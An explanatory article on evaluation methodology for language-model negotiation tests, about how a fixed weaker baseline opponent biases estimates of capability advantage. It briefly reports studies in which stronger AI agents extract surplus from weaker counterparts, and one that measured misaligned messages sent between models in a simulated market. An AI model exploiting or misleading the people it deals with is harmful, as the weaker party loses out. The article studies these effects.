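# Fixed weaker opponents in two-agent evaluations of language models, and whether they bias estimates of capability advantage

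## What is a bilateral evaluation of language models?

A bilateral evaluation is a test in which two agents interact and each one's result depends on what both do. Here the agents are language models, the programs that produce text in products such as ChatGPT. The test is usually a negotiation or a competitive game, scored in money, points or wins. The tested model is the one whose capability the researcher wants to measure (some papers call it the adversary). In many studies, every tested model faces the same opponent, called the baseline opponent, which is often weaker than the tested models.

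An ordinary benchmark scores a model's responses against an answer key, but a negotiation has no key. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *PieArena*, a benchmark built from business-school negotiation exercises, that the two parties jointly determine the outcome, so the test gets harder as the counterpart gets stronger. That is attractive when models quickly reach the top of fixed benchmarks. But the score describes a pairing, and anyone who treats it as a property of one model has to justify doing so.

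### One negotiation

In an invented example, two models haggle over a desk lamp. Under their instructions, the seller may not accept less than $40 and the buyer may not pay more than $60. Neither can see the other's limit. Economists call these limits reservation prices. Any price between them leaves both sides better off than no deal. The $20 difference between the limits is the surplus, the total gain available from trading.

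The models settle at $54. The seller gains 54 − 40 = $14 and the buyer gains 60 − 54 = $6, so the seller gets 70% of the $20 surplus and the buyer gets 30%. If the seller's limit is $s$, the buyer's limit is $b$ and the price is $p$, the seller's share is $(p-s)/(b-s)$ and the buyer's is $(b-p)/(b-s)$.

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran thousands of negotiations of this kind. The seller posts a listing price, the buyer responds, and the two alternate until one accepts or quits, for at most ten rounds. The models can write freely to each other, but they must make binding offers through a separate structured command, so that a program reading the transcript doesn't have to determine whether "I was thinking of around fifty" was an offer. In a third of the benchmark's scenarios, the buyer's limit is below the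 seller's, so no price suits both and the right outcome is to walk away.

Protocols differ between evaluations. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), both sides name a price simultaneously in each round, and the trade goes through at the midpoint of the two prices once the buyer's bid reaches the seller's ask.

### Roles, repetition and failed deals

The 70% in the example might reflect the model's negotiating skill or just its role as seller. When Bergemann and colleagues let OpenAI's o3 bargain with a copy of itself, the selling copy took 67.7% of the surplus and the buying copy 32.3%. Both sides were the same model, so a difference in capability cannot explain that split. The seller names the first price under this protocol, which probably helps. But when DeepSeek-V3 bargained with its own copy, the split was almost even, 51.5% to 48.5%, so researchers cannot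 correct for the seller's advantage by subtracting a constant from every score. They usually address this by having each model play both roles and averaging the results. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) do this explicitly to remove positional bias in *The Automated but Risky Game*, a study of buying and selling consumer goods.

*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) notes that a player's role and who starts both significantly influence results in bargaining games, so Zhu, Cui and colleagues balance who speaks first within each pairing.

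Games also need repeating because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. The same two models with the same instructions might settle at $54 today and $49 tomorrow, so a single game can mislead. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic let its Claude models trade the belongings of 69 employees in four parallel markets. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, was the seller, and for $38 when the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 sold it to the same person. That $27 difference was much larger than the average difference of $3.64 across the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other.

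Miceli-Barone and colleagues run eight trials for every combination of product and information condition, for a total of 320 per model, and draw new price limits for each trial. Zhu, Cui and colleagues run six negotiations per scenario for each way of assigning two different models to the two roles.

In the lamp example, both sides would gain zero if they failed to reach a deal, and most studies score failed negotiations that way. Where the parties have a fallback, such as another job offer, Zhu, Cui and colleagues give each side the value of its fallback and count only gains above it, so the surplus from a failed negotiation is again zero. The surplus share is then undefined, because it would be zero divided by zero, so the researcher has to decide whether to average over all negotiations or only over completed deals.

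Counting failed negotiations can change how models rank. A seller that takes 70% of the surplus in completed deals but closes only 90% of its negotiations captures 63% of the available surplus. Bergemann and colleagues rank models by this product of surplus share and deal rate. As a seller, o3 took 77.0% of the surplus in completed deals and closed 95.6% of the time, for a score of 73.6%. In the study by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini ranked first among sellers by average profit margin on completed sales, but it completed so few that its total profit suffered.

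### Two meanings of "capability advantage"

A capability advantage is the better outcome a model obtains because it is more capable. Researchers measure it with two comparisons, which differ in whose outcome they compare with the model's. The two are easy to confuse because both come from the same games.

The within-pair gap is the tested model's payoff minus its opponent's payoff in the same games. The between-model contrast is the difference between two tested models' payoffs under the same conditions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that models A and B each trade lamps with a baseline opponent C, once in each role, with the same limits of $40 and $60.

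| Negotiation | Price | Tested model's gain | C's gain | Within-pair gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sells to C | $54 | $14 | $6 | +$8 |
| A buys from C | $50 | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| B sells to C | $52 | $12 | $8 | +$4 |
| B buys from C | $52 | $8 | $12 | −$4 |

Averaged over the two roles, A gains $12 and its gap over C is $4. B gains $10 and its gap over C is zero, so B and C are equal at this game. The between-model contrast is 12 − 10 = $2 in A's favor. A's advantage is therefore $4 when compared with C and $2 when compared with B.

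The two measures also respond differently when the tested models don't switch roles. If they only ever sold, B would appear to beat C by $4, entirely because of the role. The difference between A and B would still be correct in this example, because A does $2 better than B in either role and the seller's advantage cancels when both have it.

A failed deal can lower a model's average gain while improving its within-pair gap. Suppose B's purchase had collapsed. B would gain nothing from it instead of $8, so its average gain would drop from $10 to $6. But its average gap would rise from zero to +$2, because a failed deal counts as a tie and B had been losing that negotiation by $4. A model can therefore improve its within-pair gap by walking away from trades that would have left it better off.

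Miceli-Barone and colleagues report the within-pair gap, which they call "seller's advantage", for models bargaining against copies of themselves. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both sides, the buyer's share of the surplus exceeded the seller's by 41 percentage points when only the seller knew both price limits. When only the buyer knew them, the seller's share was 36 points larger. Bargaining theory predicts instead that the informed side should profit. Because identical models can produce gaps this large, attributing a within-pair gap to capability requires careful control of role and information.

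The contrast between two models can depend on which role they play. Zhu, Sun and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 buy from a copy of itself and from the much older GPT-3.5. It got 6.1% off the retail price from the copy and 17.4% off from GPT-3.5, a contrast of about 11 percentage points between the two sellers. When R1 was always the seller, R1 as buyer got 6.1% off and GPT-3.5 got 3.0%, a contrast of only 3 points. The contrast in the table was the same in both roles, but that won't always hold, so role swapping is worth the trouble for contrasts too. These figures cover only 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal, so they leave out whatever the models lost by failing to agree.

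Project Deal also measured a contrast between Opus and Haiku agents. In two of its four markets, each participant had an even chance of being represented by either model. Comparing sales of the same item, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller obtained $2.68 more than a Haiku seller and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. However, the agents chose their own trading partners, and Anthropic acknowledges that the estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

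### Measuring capability outside the game

Neither comparison alone shows that the winner is the more capable model. A researcher also needs a measure of capability that does not come from those games, and has to check whether it correlates with the game results.

One source is benchmark scores, such as those from MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), MATH (mathematics problems) or GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Another is human preference. The website Arena collects people's votes between models' answers and, as Arena's *FAQ* explains, converts them into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method closely related to the Elo system of chess. An Elo rating is a strength score whose difference between two players predicts the chance that one beats the other. In the standard form, which *The Token Games* (2026) uses for puzzle duels between language models, the probability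 that A beats B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_B - E_A)/400}}$$

where $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the two ratings. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives about 64%, and a lead of 400 gives about 91%. Only differences count. Adding 1,000 to every rating would change no prediction, so researchers pin one model to an arbitrary value and place the rest relative to it.

An Elo rating based on human votes about chat answers is independent evidence about a model that negotiates well, whereas correlating negotiation results with a rating fitted to those same results would be circular. Even a general-purpose "game strength" may not exist. *Game Arena* (2026) had models play several competitive games and found that their rankings were clear within each game but not consistent across games.

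Zhu, Sun and colleagues combined each model's discounts as a buyer, price resistance as a seller and total profit into one negotiation score. The score's correlation was 0.93 with MMLU, 0.87 with MATH, 0.80 with GPQA and 0.53 with model size, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. These figures rest on at most nine models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to o3. Almost any sensible test would separate those two, so a high correlation over such a wide range gives little evidence about whether the better of two similar models gets better deals.

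Other studies found a looser connection between capability and negotiation results. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) reports a generally positive relation between benchmark scores and results in a buying-and-selling game, with exceptions. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistently strong correlation between model size and negotiation performance. In one supply-chain setting in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the small GPT-4o-mini made significantly more profit as a buyer than the far stronger GPT-5.2, because GPT-5.2 agreed to more even splits. A model may therefore earn a lower payoff because it is disposed to take less than it could.

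### Choosing the opponent

A researcher has several options for the other side of the table.

- A copy of the tested model equalizes capability, which suits the study of role and information effects.
- One fixed model, like the DeepSeek-R1 that Zhu, Sun and colleagues set against Qwen models of six sizes, gives every tested model the same counterpart.
- A scripted program follows rules that someone wrote in advance; the one in *RuleSmith* (2026), a study of game balancing, picks legal moves at random, and both language models that played it won every game.
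- A random draw leaves the choice of opponent to chance, within a stated pool of candidates.
- Every other model in the study can serve in turn, as in the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, where five models met in all 25 combinations of buyer and seller.

The word "baseline" is also used in a different kind of test, in which the models don't interact. A judge, often itself a language model, compares the tested model's answer to a prompt with a baseline model's answer and picks the better one. *JudgeArena* (2026), a software framework for such comparisons, warns that a single fixed baseline can also cause problems here. The results may be non-transitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C, and a judge may favor answers that resemble its own.

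But the baseline in that test is a reference answer, a finished text. Replacing it may change the judge's verdict but not the tested model's answer. An opponent in a negotiation reacts to what the tested model does, and so changes the situation in which that model has to act. Bergemann and colleagues recorded how often sellers agreed to a loss in the 200 scenarios where no price was acceptable to both sides. GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5% of them when o3 was the buyer. Its average over all five buyers was 2.3%, which implies that it never did so with the other four.

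## Why hold the opponent constant?

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two models is the better negotiator. Model A sells a lamp to one buyer for $54, and model B sells an identical lamp to a different buyer for $50. But A's buyer may have been an old model that gives in quickly, and B's buyer a strong one. Because both the seller and the buyer changed between the two sales, the researcher can't tell from the prices alone how much of the $4 difference is due to each, a problem statisticians call confounding.

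The usual remedy is to give both models the same buyer. In the invented table above, A sold to C for $54 and B sold to C for $52. C's skill can't explain the $2 difference, because both sellers faced it. C will behave differently in the two negotiations because A and B make different offers, but it has to react to any given offer in the same way. Then, apart from luck, which repeated games average out, the price difference must come from something the sellers did differently.

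This only works for the between-model contrast. The within-pair gap compares each model with C, so it still depends on how good C is.

If opponents differ, it is hard to know how much to mark down scores earned against weak ones, and even the direction of that correction can be wrong. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) paired GPT-4.1 with two partners in a board game where each player depends on the other's help. GPT-4.1 scored evenly with the similarly strong Claude Haiku 4.5. With the weaker Qwen-3-30B, in the version without enforceable contracts, GPT-4.1 scored zero when it moved first. Haiku had kept all of its promises to pay on GPT-4.1's behalf, while Qwen kept 6% of them and turned down trades that would have helped both sides. A correction that assumed weak opponents inflate scores would have marked GPT-4.1 down, even though its weak opponent had already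 reduced its score to zero. The effect is probably smaller in haggling over a price, which involves less cooperation than this game, but both sides must still agree to a deal.

Erica Zhang, Fangzhao Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *TERMS-Bench* that most existing negotiation tests are confounded. When the counterpart is another language model, nobody has specified its preferences or strategy, so the outcome reflects both the tested model's competence and variation in the counterpart. They therefore wrote a program to play the other side and had 13 language models each play the same 1,800 negotiations against it. Before each negotiation, the program draws a price limit, a level of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive), all hidden from the tested model. Fixed probabilistic rules then determine whether the program accepts, walks away or makes a new offer. Because the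 researchers know those rules, they can calculate the best possible play and measure how far each model falls short of it. The leading models closed nearly all the available deals but differed in how much of the surplus they obtained.

Part of their criticism applies even when the opponent is a language model that never changes. Nobody can calculate the best play against GPT-4.1, so it's hard to say why a tested model did badly against it. Diagnosing mistakes is much easier when the opponent's rules are known. But a researcher can still rank models by how well they do against GPT-4.1, which only requires it to stay constant.

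### Why self-play can't show an advantage

If each model bargains with a copy of itself, every model gets the same score, so the scores can't show which model is more capable. This method may seem an even simpler way to treat all models alike, because each one faces an opponent of equal ability and the researcher doesn't have to choose a baseline.

Suppose a model takes a share $v$ of the surplus when it sells to its copy. The copy, as buyer, takes the remaining $1-v$. Averaged over the two roles, the model's share is

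$$\frac{v + (1-v)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

whatever the value of $v$. The lopsided split between o3 and its copy and the nearly even one between DeepSeek-V3 and its copy both average exactly 50%. If a developer trains a model to bargain harder, the copy across the table bargains harder too. The price may move toward the seller or the buyer, but the average can't move. Counting failed deals as zero changes this a little. A model that closes a fraction $q$ of its negotiations then averages $q/2$ of the available surplus, so self-play can separate models that reach agreement from models that don't. It still can't show which of them would get the better price from the other.

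In games where the players can make the total larger or smaller, self-play scores do vary between models, because better players find more of the available gains. These scores are a useful measure of joint efficiency, but not of advantage. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) had groups of people and groups of GPT-4o agents trade colored chips whose values differed from player to player. The language models achieved 62% of the theoretical bound on surplus and the people 59%, although they traded in very different ways. One couldn't predict from these near-equal totals who would come out ahead if a person traded with GPT-4o. Statistical agents built on Bayesian reasoning reached up to 80% by proposing highly self-interested trades, many of which the others rejected, but this is also a group result and doesn't measure how much one of those agents would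 gain from a different kind of trader.

Self-play is useful for studying the effects of role and information, but researchers need two different models in the same game to measure a capability advantage.

### Capability, joint gains and extraction

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, a study for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Joie Zhang, Danqi Chen and colleagues asked whether a more capable agent enlarges the joint surplus or takes an unfair share of it from a weaker counterpart. The answer affects anyone who delegates a purchase or a contract to an AI agent. In *Agentic Inequality* (2026), Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues warn that differences in agents' capabilities could leave the weaker party worse off when consumers negotiate with firms.

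Joie Zhang and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with more than 30 models. There were three negotiation games, each lasting several turns:

- item allocation, in which the agents divide up a set of items
- treaty bargaining, in which they negotiate a diplomatic accord
- participatory budgeting, in which they decide what to fund together and how to share the cost

The researchers ran sweeps, in which they varied one factor across a range of values and observed the results. They varied capability by using models with different Elo ratings on Arena (formerly LMArena, the name used in the study) and by changing the reasoning budget, which is the amount of text a model may produce to think through a problem before it answers. They also varied the number of agents, up to ten, and the degree of competition, which is how far one agent's gain is another's loss.

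Joint efficiency rose with capability, and so did the surplus that stronger agents extracted from weaker ones. An invented example shows how both can happen at once. Two weak agents divide some items inefficiently and realize 60 points of a possible 100, 30 each. A stronger agent then replaces one of them and finds better swaps, which raises the total to 80, but it keeps 52 and leaves 28 for its counterpart. The pair is more efficient, but the weak agent is 2 points worse off, so the change isn't a Pareto improvement, which makes someone better off and nobody worse off. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* concludes that choosing a more capable agent doesn't guarantee a Pareto improvement. Self-play would have shown the larger total but not the uneven split, because it doesn't pair unequal agents.

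To call a split unfair, one needs a standard of fairness. A Princeton senior thesis of the same title (April 2026) uses an exploitation index, which compares outcomes with what a theory of fair division would prescribe. For the first two games the standard is the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over no deal. For the lamp, that means choosing the price $p$ that maximizes

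$$(p-40)(60-p)$$

which gives $p = 50$, an even split. A seller who gets $54 has therefore taken $4 more than the fair share. For participatory budgeting the standard is Lindahl cost sharing, under which people contribute to a shared project according to how much they value it. If a $90 project is worth $120 to one participant and $60 to another, a simple version would charge them $60 and $30.

The crossover from fair to exploitative play lies within the range of current frontier models, so some of the strongest are already past it. Outcomes in treaty bargaining were more stable despite differences in capability than those in the other two games, although the thesis found its strongest signs of exploitation in item allocation and diplomatic accords. In participatory budgeting, the agents' main difficulty when resources were scarce was coordinating. More competition lowered the agents' total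 payoff, and at high levels of competition, more capability no longer moved the results steadily in one direction. In early experiments with more than two agents, capability advantages could persist and sometimes grow as agents formed coalitions or settled on an obvious shared choice.

A larger reasoning budget, by contrast, did not reliably improve bargaining results. "Capability" is therefore an imprecise term for what drives the main finding. Models with higher Elo ratings differ from lower-rated ones in training, size and typical behavior as well as reasoning ability, and the sweep over ratings changes all of these together.

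*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues) compared human negotiators with four language models and found that negotiating ability did not improve with better models. A sample of four models can reveal only a very steep trend, so the much broader sweep in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* deserves more weight on that point. But that paper also found that a model's developer predicted the direction in which surplus flowed more reliably than the model's capability rank did.

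*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) looked for exploitation in the emails that twelve models sent one another in a simulated market. It ranked the models by the profit each made when running a business alone. Stronger models did not aim misaligned messages disproportionately at weaker ones, and a model's rank had almost no correlation (−0.07) with how often it sent such messages. This is consistent with the finding about surplus, because a model can get a better price without misleading anyone. It also suggests that "extraction" in the larger study needn't involve deceit.

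How much of the main result can be attributed to capability depends on the opponents. If they had become stronger along with the tested models, part of the growth in extraction would have been hidden, as in self-play. If they had differed in some other way, that difference would again have confounded the comparison. In their abstract, Joie Zhang and colleagues describe the opponents only as weaker agents and do not name a baseline opponent.

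### The cost of playing everyone

With 30 models, a full round robin needs

$$\frac{30 \times 29}{2} = 435$$

pairings. With one outside baseline, it takes 30. (If the baseline is itself one of the 30, the other 29 models need only one pairing each.) Suppose each pairing plays 20 games in each role, or 40 in all. The baseline design then takes 1,200 games and the round robin 17,400, and every one of them involves paying for two models to exchange messages over several rounds.

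The gap widens as more models are added, because the number of pairings in a round robin rises roughly with the square of the number of models. A 31st model would need 40 new games against the baseline, or 1,200 against all its predecessors. At the scale of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, 5,000 two-player games spread evenly over the 435 pairings of 30 models and three types of game would give each pairing about four games of each type, before the degree of competition is varied. Against a single baseline, each model could play each type about 55 times.

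These figures somewhat overstate the case against round robins. Every game in a round robin is between two tested models, so it yields information about both. If the researcher has money for only 1,200 games, a round robin gives each model 80 games, against 40 with the baseline. Each pairing would get fewer than three games, far too few to show how those two models fare against each other, but each model's average over many opponents could still be reasonably precise. The saving is therefore smaller when the researcher needs only an overall ranking than when they need a precise result for each pairing.

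A constant opponent also lets researchers add new models without replaying the old games. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) added nine language models to an existing tournament of programmed negotiators in a simulated market of shippers and carriers. Because the programmed roster stayed fixed, the nine could be compared without playing one another. Two research groups that use the same baseline, game and instructions can likewise put their results in one table, even if they test different models or work in different years.

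### Keeping the baseline the same

Both conveniences depend on the baseline staying the same from the first test to the last. In the invented table, A gained $12 on average against C and B gained $10. Suppose the researcher tested A in January and B in June, and C became a tougher bargainer in between, so that any opponent gained $2 less per lamp. Then A and B would be equally good and the whole difference would come from the change in C, but the table would look the same. This is the original confounding again, with one opponent at two dates in place of two opponents.

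That could easily happen, because most commercial models run on their providers' computers and researchers request them by name over the internet. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested whether a model requested by the same name behaves the same way over time. The model had to decide how much to invest in a startup whose founder's name and university varied. Facchini gave the same prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on September 14, 2025 and again exactly a year later, 5,400 times on each date. Both times, the request specified a dated version of the model, which providers offer to customers who want a model that doesn't change.

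The model's preferences had shifted. Facchini measured nine effects of a founder's background on the investment, and they differed between the two dates in a joint test (p = 0.005). For example, the extra money for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. It was 0.38 five weeks later, so the drop doesn't look like ordinary variation between runs. However, none of the nine changes was significant on its own under the strictest test, and the 2025 records don't include the provider's confirmation of which model answered. Facchini also couldn't determine whether OpenAI had changed how it runs the model or replaced it with a different one.

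Models can also change faster than that. Facchini tested six models in September 2026 and again five weeks later, in October. Over that time, Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, though three of the models showed no reliable change. On October 8, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It disclosed the switch in its changelog, but a researcher who read only the model's answers would have had no warning of it.

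These figures come from investment decisions, not negotiations, so we can't use them to estimate how much a drifting baseline would add to the price of a lamp. But the differences researchers hope to detect between similar models are often small, so even modest drift could matter.

Sometimes the baseline model becomes unavailable. Of the four models that Facchini tested in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available by the same route a year later, and OpenAI has announced that it will shut that model down on January 14, 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice, although its stated policy is six. Other providers' stated notice periods for their standard models range from six months down to none. Round robins have this problem too, and in one respect it is worse for them, because a new model can't play every earlier model if most of them are gone. A fixed-opponent design needs only its baseline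 to remain available, but it can't continue without it.

Researchers can protect themselves by choosing a baseline they control, such as a program like the one in *TERMS-Bench* or a model with downloadable weights (the numbers that define a trained model) run on their own machines. Even then, the surrounding software has to reproduce the same conditions. The simulation in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* ran for days and had to restart after crashes. It set its random numbers using a Python function that gives different results each time a program starts, so the same simulated day could unfold differently after a restart. The researchers noticed the problem when they found conflicting outcomes recorded for the same day. They replaced the function and kept one valid result per day.

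If the baseline has to be a commercial model, the researcher can retest a few earlier models whenever they add a new one. If A's average against C has fallen from $12 to $10 by June, then either C or A has probably changed, and B's $10 no longer looks like a poor result. When a provider announces that it will shut down the baseline, the researcher can have several models play against both the baseline and its replacement before the shutdown, to link the two sets of scores. But adjusting all the earlier scores by the average difference assumes that the replacement is tougher or easier by the same amount for every model.

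## What does a score against one opponent estimate?

A tougher opponent may cost some models more points than others. In an invented example, two new models, A and B, each bargain with three opponents in both roles and obtain these percentages of the surplus:

| Opponent | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70 | 62 | +8 |
| Middle | 50 | 54 | −4 |
| Strong | 36 | 49 | −13 |
| Mean | 52 | 55 | −3 |

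A researcher who chose the weak opponent as the baseline would report that A is 8 points better than B. A researcher who tested both models against all three opponents would report that B is 3 points better on average. Even if both researchers made no measurement errors and ran enough games that luck no longer mattered, their answers would still differ by 11 points.

A pattern like this could arise if A opens with extreme demands. The weak opponent would give in to them, but the strong one would make extreme demands of its own and hold out longer. If B starts closer to the middle, it would get less than A does from the weak opponent but also lose less to the strong one.

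### Splitting a score into parts

Statisticians describe results like these with an additive model that includes an interaction. Let $Y_{ij}$ be the result of tested model $i$ in one game against opponent $j$. Then

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + g_{ij} + \varepsilon$$

- $\mu$ is the average over all the tested models and all the opponents in the pool, which is 53.5 here.
- $a_i$ is the main effect of model $i$, meaning how far its own average over the pool lies above or below $\mu$. It is −1.5 for A and +1.5 for B.
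- $b_j$ is the main effect of opponent $j$. It is positive for an easy opponent, because $Y$ counts the tested model's points: +12.5 for the weak opponent, −1.5 for the middle one and −11 for the strong one.
- $g_{ij}$ is the interaction effect, meaning how much better or worse model $i$ does against opponent $j$ than the other terms predict.
- $\varepsilon$ is the luck of a single game.

Based on the main effects alone, A's expected score against the weak opponent is 53.5 − 1.5 + 12.5 = 64.5%. A actually scores 70%, so its interaction effect there is +5.5. B's expected score is 67.5%, but it scores only 62%, so its interaction effect is −5.5.

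A's interaction effects against the three opponents are +5.5, −0.5 and −5. They must sum to zero because A's main effect already includes anything A does equally well against all three, so the interaction effects contain only what is specific to each pairing.

### What cancels and what remains

Suppose models $i$ and $k$ both play the same baseline, opponent 0. Averaged over many games, the difference between their scores is

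$$(\mu + a_i + b_0 + g_{i0}) - (\mu + a_k + b_0 + g_{k0}) = (a_i - a_k) + (g_{i0} - g_{k0})$$

The baseline's strength, $b_0$, appears in both scores and cancels in their difference. This is the formal version of the argument for giving both sellers the same buyer. If the sellers faced different opponents, $j$ and $l$, the difference would also contain $b_j - b_l$.

The interaction doesn't cancel, because it depends on the pairing and not only on the baseline. In the example, the main effects put A 3 points behind B. Against the weak baseline, the interaction adds 5.5 points to A's score and subtracts 5.5 from B's, which shifts the difference by 11 points in A's favor. The researcher therefore observes an 8-point lead for A.

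Whether the 8 points are a biased estimate therefore depends on what the researcher wants to know. An estimate is unbiased if it would be right on average over many repetitions of the study. The score is an unbiased estimate of A's advantage against this opponent, which is 8 points, but a biased estimate of A's average advantage across the pool. The bias equals the interaction difference, $g_{i0} - g_{k0}$.

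$b_0$ counts twice in the within-pair gap, because each point a weak opponent gives up is both a gain for the tested model and a loss for the opponent. If every negotiation ends in a deal, A beats the weak opponent by 70 − 30 = 40 points and loses to the strong one by 64 − 36 = 28 points.

Bias also depends on the pool of opponents used as the reference, and an average advantage is defined only once the researcher specifies those opponents and how often each one appears. With only the weak and middle opponents, A would average 60 and B 58, so A would be the better model. With all three kinds in the pool and the other two equally common, A would come out ahead once weak opponents made up more than about 52% of it. A firm that expects its purchasing agent to deal mostly with cheap, simple sales bots might reasonably prefer A.

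A researcher who has only the baseline games can't calculate the bias and subtract it. The two scores, 70 and 62, fit the example, in which B is 3 points better than A over the pool, but they would fit equally well if A were 8 points better than B against every opponent. Each score is a single sum of $\mu$, $a_i$, $b_0$ and $g_{i0}$, so no analysis of the scores can separate $a_i$ from $g_{i0}$. To separate them, the same models have to play at least one other opponent.

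### Levels, slopes and rankings

Interaction matters more for some claims than for others. Suppose four models have Arena ratings 100 points apart and play three baselines. The figures are again invented percentages of the surplus.

| Arena rating | Mean over the pool | Baseline P | Baseline Q | Baseline R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1200 | 40 | 55 | 60 | 80 |
| 1300 | 45 | 60 | 68 | 82 |
| 1400 | 50 | 65 | 76 | 84 |
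| 1500 | 55 | 70 | 84 | 86 |

All three baselines raise scores because they are easier than the average opponent. A claim such as "this model obtains 70% of the surplus" therefore means little unless the opponent is also named. A change in the overall level of scores does not distort comparisons between models.

Baseline P raises every score by 15 points. Part of that could be an interaction, in the loose sense that P has some weakness that all four models exploit. But if the interaction is uniform, so that $g_{i0}$ is the same number $c$ for every model, then

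$$(a_i + c) - (a_k + c) = a_i - a_k$$

and every difference between models is correct, as is the ranking. A uniform interaction has the same effect on the scores as a lower strength for the baseline, and in the formal model it would simply be part of $b_0$.

Baselines Q and R change the slope, meaning how many points of surplus go with each extra 100 points of rating. The true figure over the pool is 5. Against Q it is 8, because stronger models are better at exploiting whatever is wrong with Q. Against R it is only 2, as can happen under saturation, when nearly all the models score close to the maximum. If the main effect rises by $\beta$ for each unit of capability and the interaction with the baseline changes by $\gamma_0$, the observed slope is

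$$\beta + \gamma_0$$

The ranking is still correct in both columns. It would reverse only if $\gamma_0$ were negative and larger than $\beta$.

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* finds that stronger agents extract more surplus, which is a claim about the slope of surplus against capability. The estimated slope can be roughly right even if some models happen to suit the baseline and others don't, because these irregular effects scatter the models above and below the line and largely average out across 30 models. A shared tendency, like the one in column Q, doesn't average out, and adding more models would only make the researcher more certain that the slope is 8. Such a study can therefore badly misestimate the size of the effect even when it gets the direction right.

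Rankings are most likely to be reversed between similar models. Two models swap places against the baseline only when the interaction difference favors the worse one by more than the better one's true lead. B's lead over A was 3 points, so an interaction difference of 11 was enough to reverse their order. If B had been 20 points better over the pool, the same interaction difference would have left it 9 points ahead against the weak baseline.

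### Why more games don't help

Researchers usually respond to a doubtful result by collecting more data. Suppose A's and B's shares each vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 20 points. If each model plays $n$ games, the standard error of the difference between their averages is $\sqrt{2 \times 20^2 / n}$, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. The middle column of this table shows that interval for an estimate of exactly 8.

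| Games per model | 95% interval against the weak baseline | Typical miss with a randomly chosen baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | −0.8 to 16.8 | 9.7 points |
| 400 | 5.2 to 10.8 | 8.7 points |
| 4,000 | 7.1 to 8.9 | 8.6 points |

As games against the weak baseline accumulate, the interval shrinks around 8, but the average over the pool is −3. With 40 games, a careful researcher would say the evidence doesn't show which model is the better negotiator. With 4,000 games, the same researcher would confidently conclude that A is better, which is correct against the weak baseline but wrong over the pool.

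The last column is for a researcher who picks one of the three opponents at random, tests both models against it and treats the result as the average over the pool. Even with unlimited games, the result would be off by 11 points, 1 point or 10 points, depending on the opponent. The typical miss, calculated as a root mean square, is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{11^2 + 1^2 + 10^2}{3} + \frac{800}{n}}$$

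The first term under the root is 74 and doesn't depend on $n$. Going from 40 games to 400 reduces the typical miss by one point, and going from 400 to 4,000 reduces it by a tenth of a point.

### Clark's fallacy

The psychologist Herbert Clark described this mistake in 1973 and called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) describes the thought experiment he used to illustrate it, which came from an earlier researcher, Coleman. Two experimenters want to know whether people are better at some task, such as spelling, with nouns or with verbs, when in fact there is no difference. The first experimenter draws some nouns and some verbs at random, gives the same words to all her participants and finds that they do significantly better on the nouns. The second draws different words and finds that people do significantly better on the verbs.

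Some words are harder to spell than others, and each experimenter happened to draw a set in which the nouns and verbs weren't equally hard. Their conclusions are true of the words they used but not of nouns and verbs in general. Adding participants would make both experimenters more confident without correcting the error, because all the participants would spell the same words.

In a fixed-opponent evaluation, the opponent corresponds to the word list and the repeated games correspond to the participants. The researcher treats a fixed effect as constant across everything the conclusion is meant to cover, whereas a random effect varies and the study includes only a sample of its cases. The fallacy is to treat the words, or the opponent, as a fixed effect when the conclusion requires a random one.

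Ball and colleagues showed how large the error can be with a language model on its own. In 2024 they asked GPT-4, now a very old model, to count how often "mango" appeared in 20-word lists made up of "mango" and "peach". It was right in 48.2% of 500 trials, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way by the standard formula. Accuracy rose to 76.2% when they reworded the question slightly, and fell to 29.6% when they kept the original wording but replaced the fruits with "airedale" and "aspidistra". The 4-point margin was fair for the original question about those fruits, but Ball and colleagues point out that such a margin is only a lower bound for counting in general, where the true margin could be many times wider.

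In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated how often this produces false findings. In extreme cases, the two common tests they examined found a nonexistent effect at least ten times as often as intended, so a test meant to do this 5% of the time would do it at least half the time.

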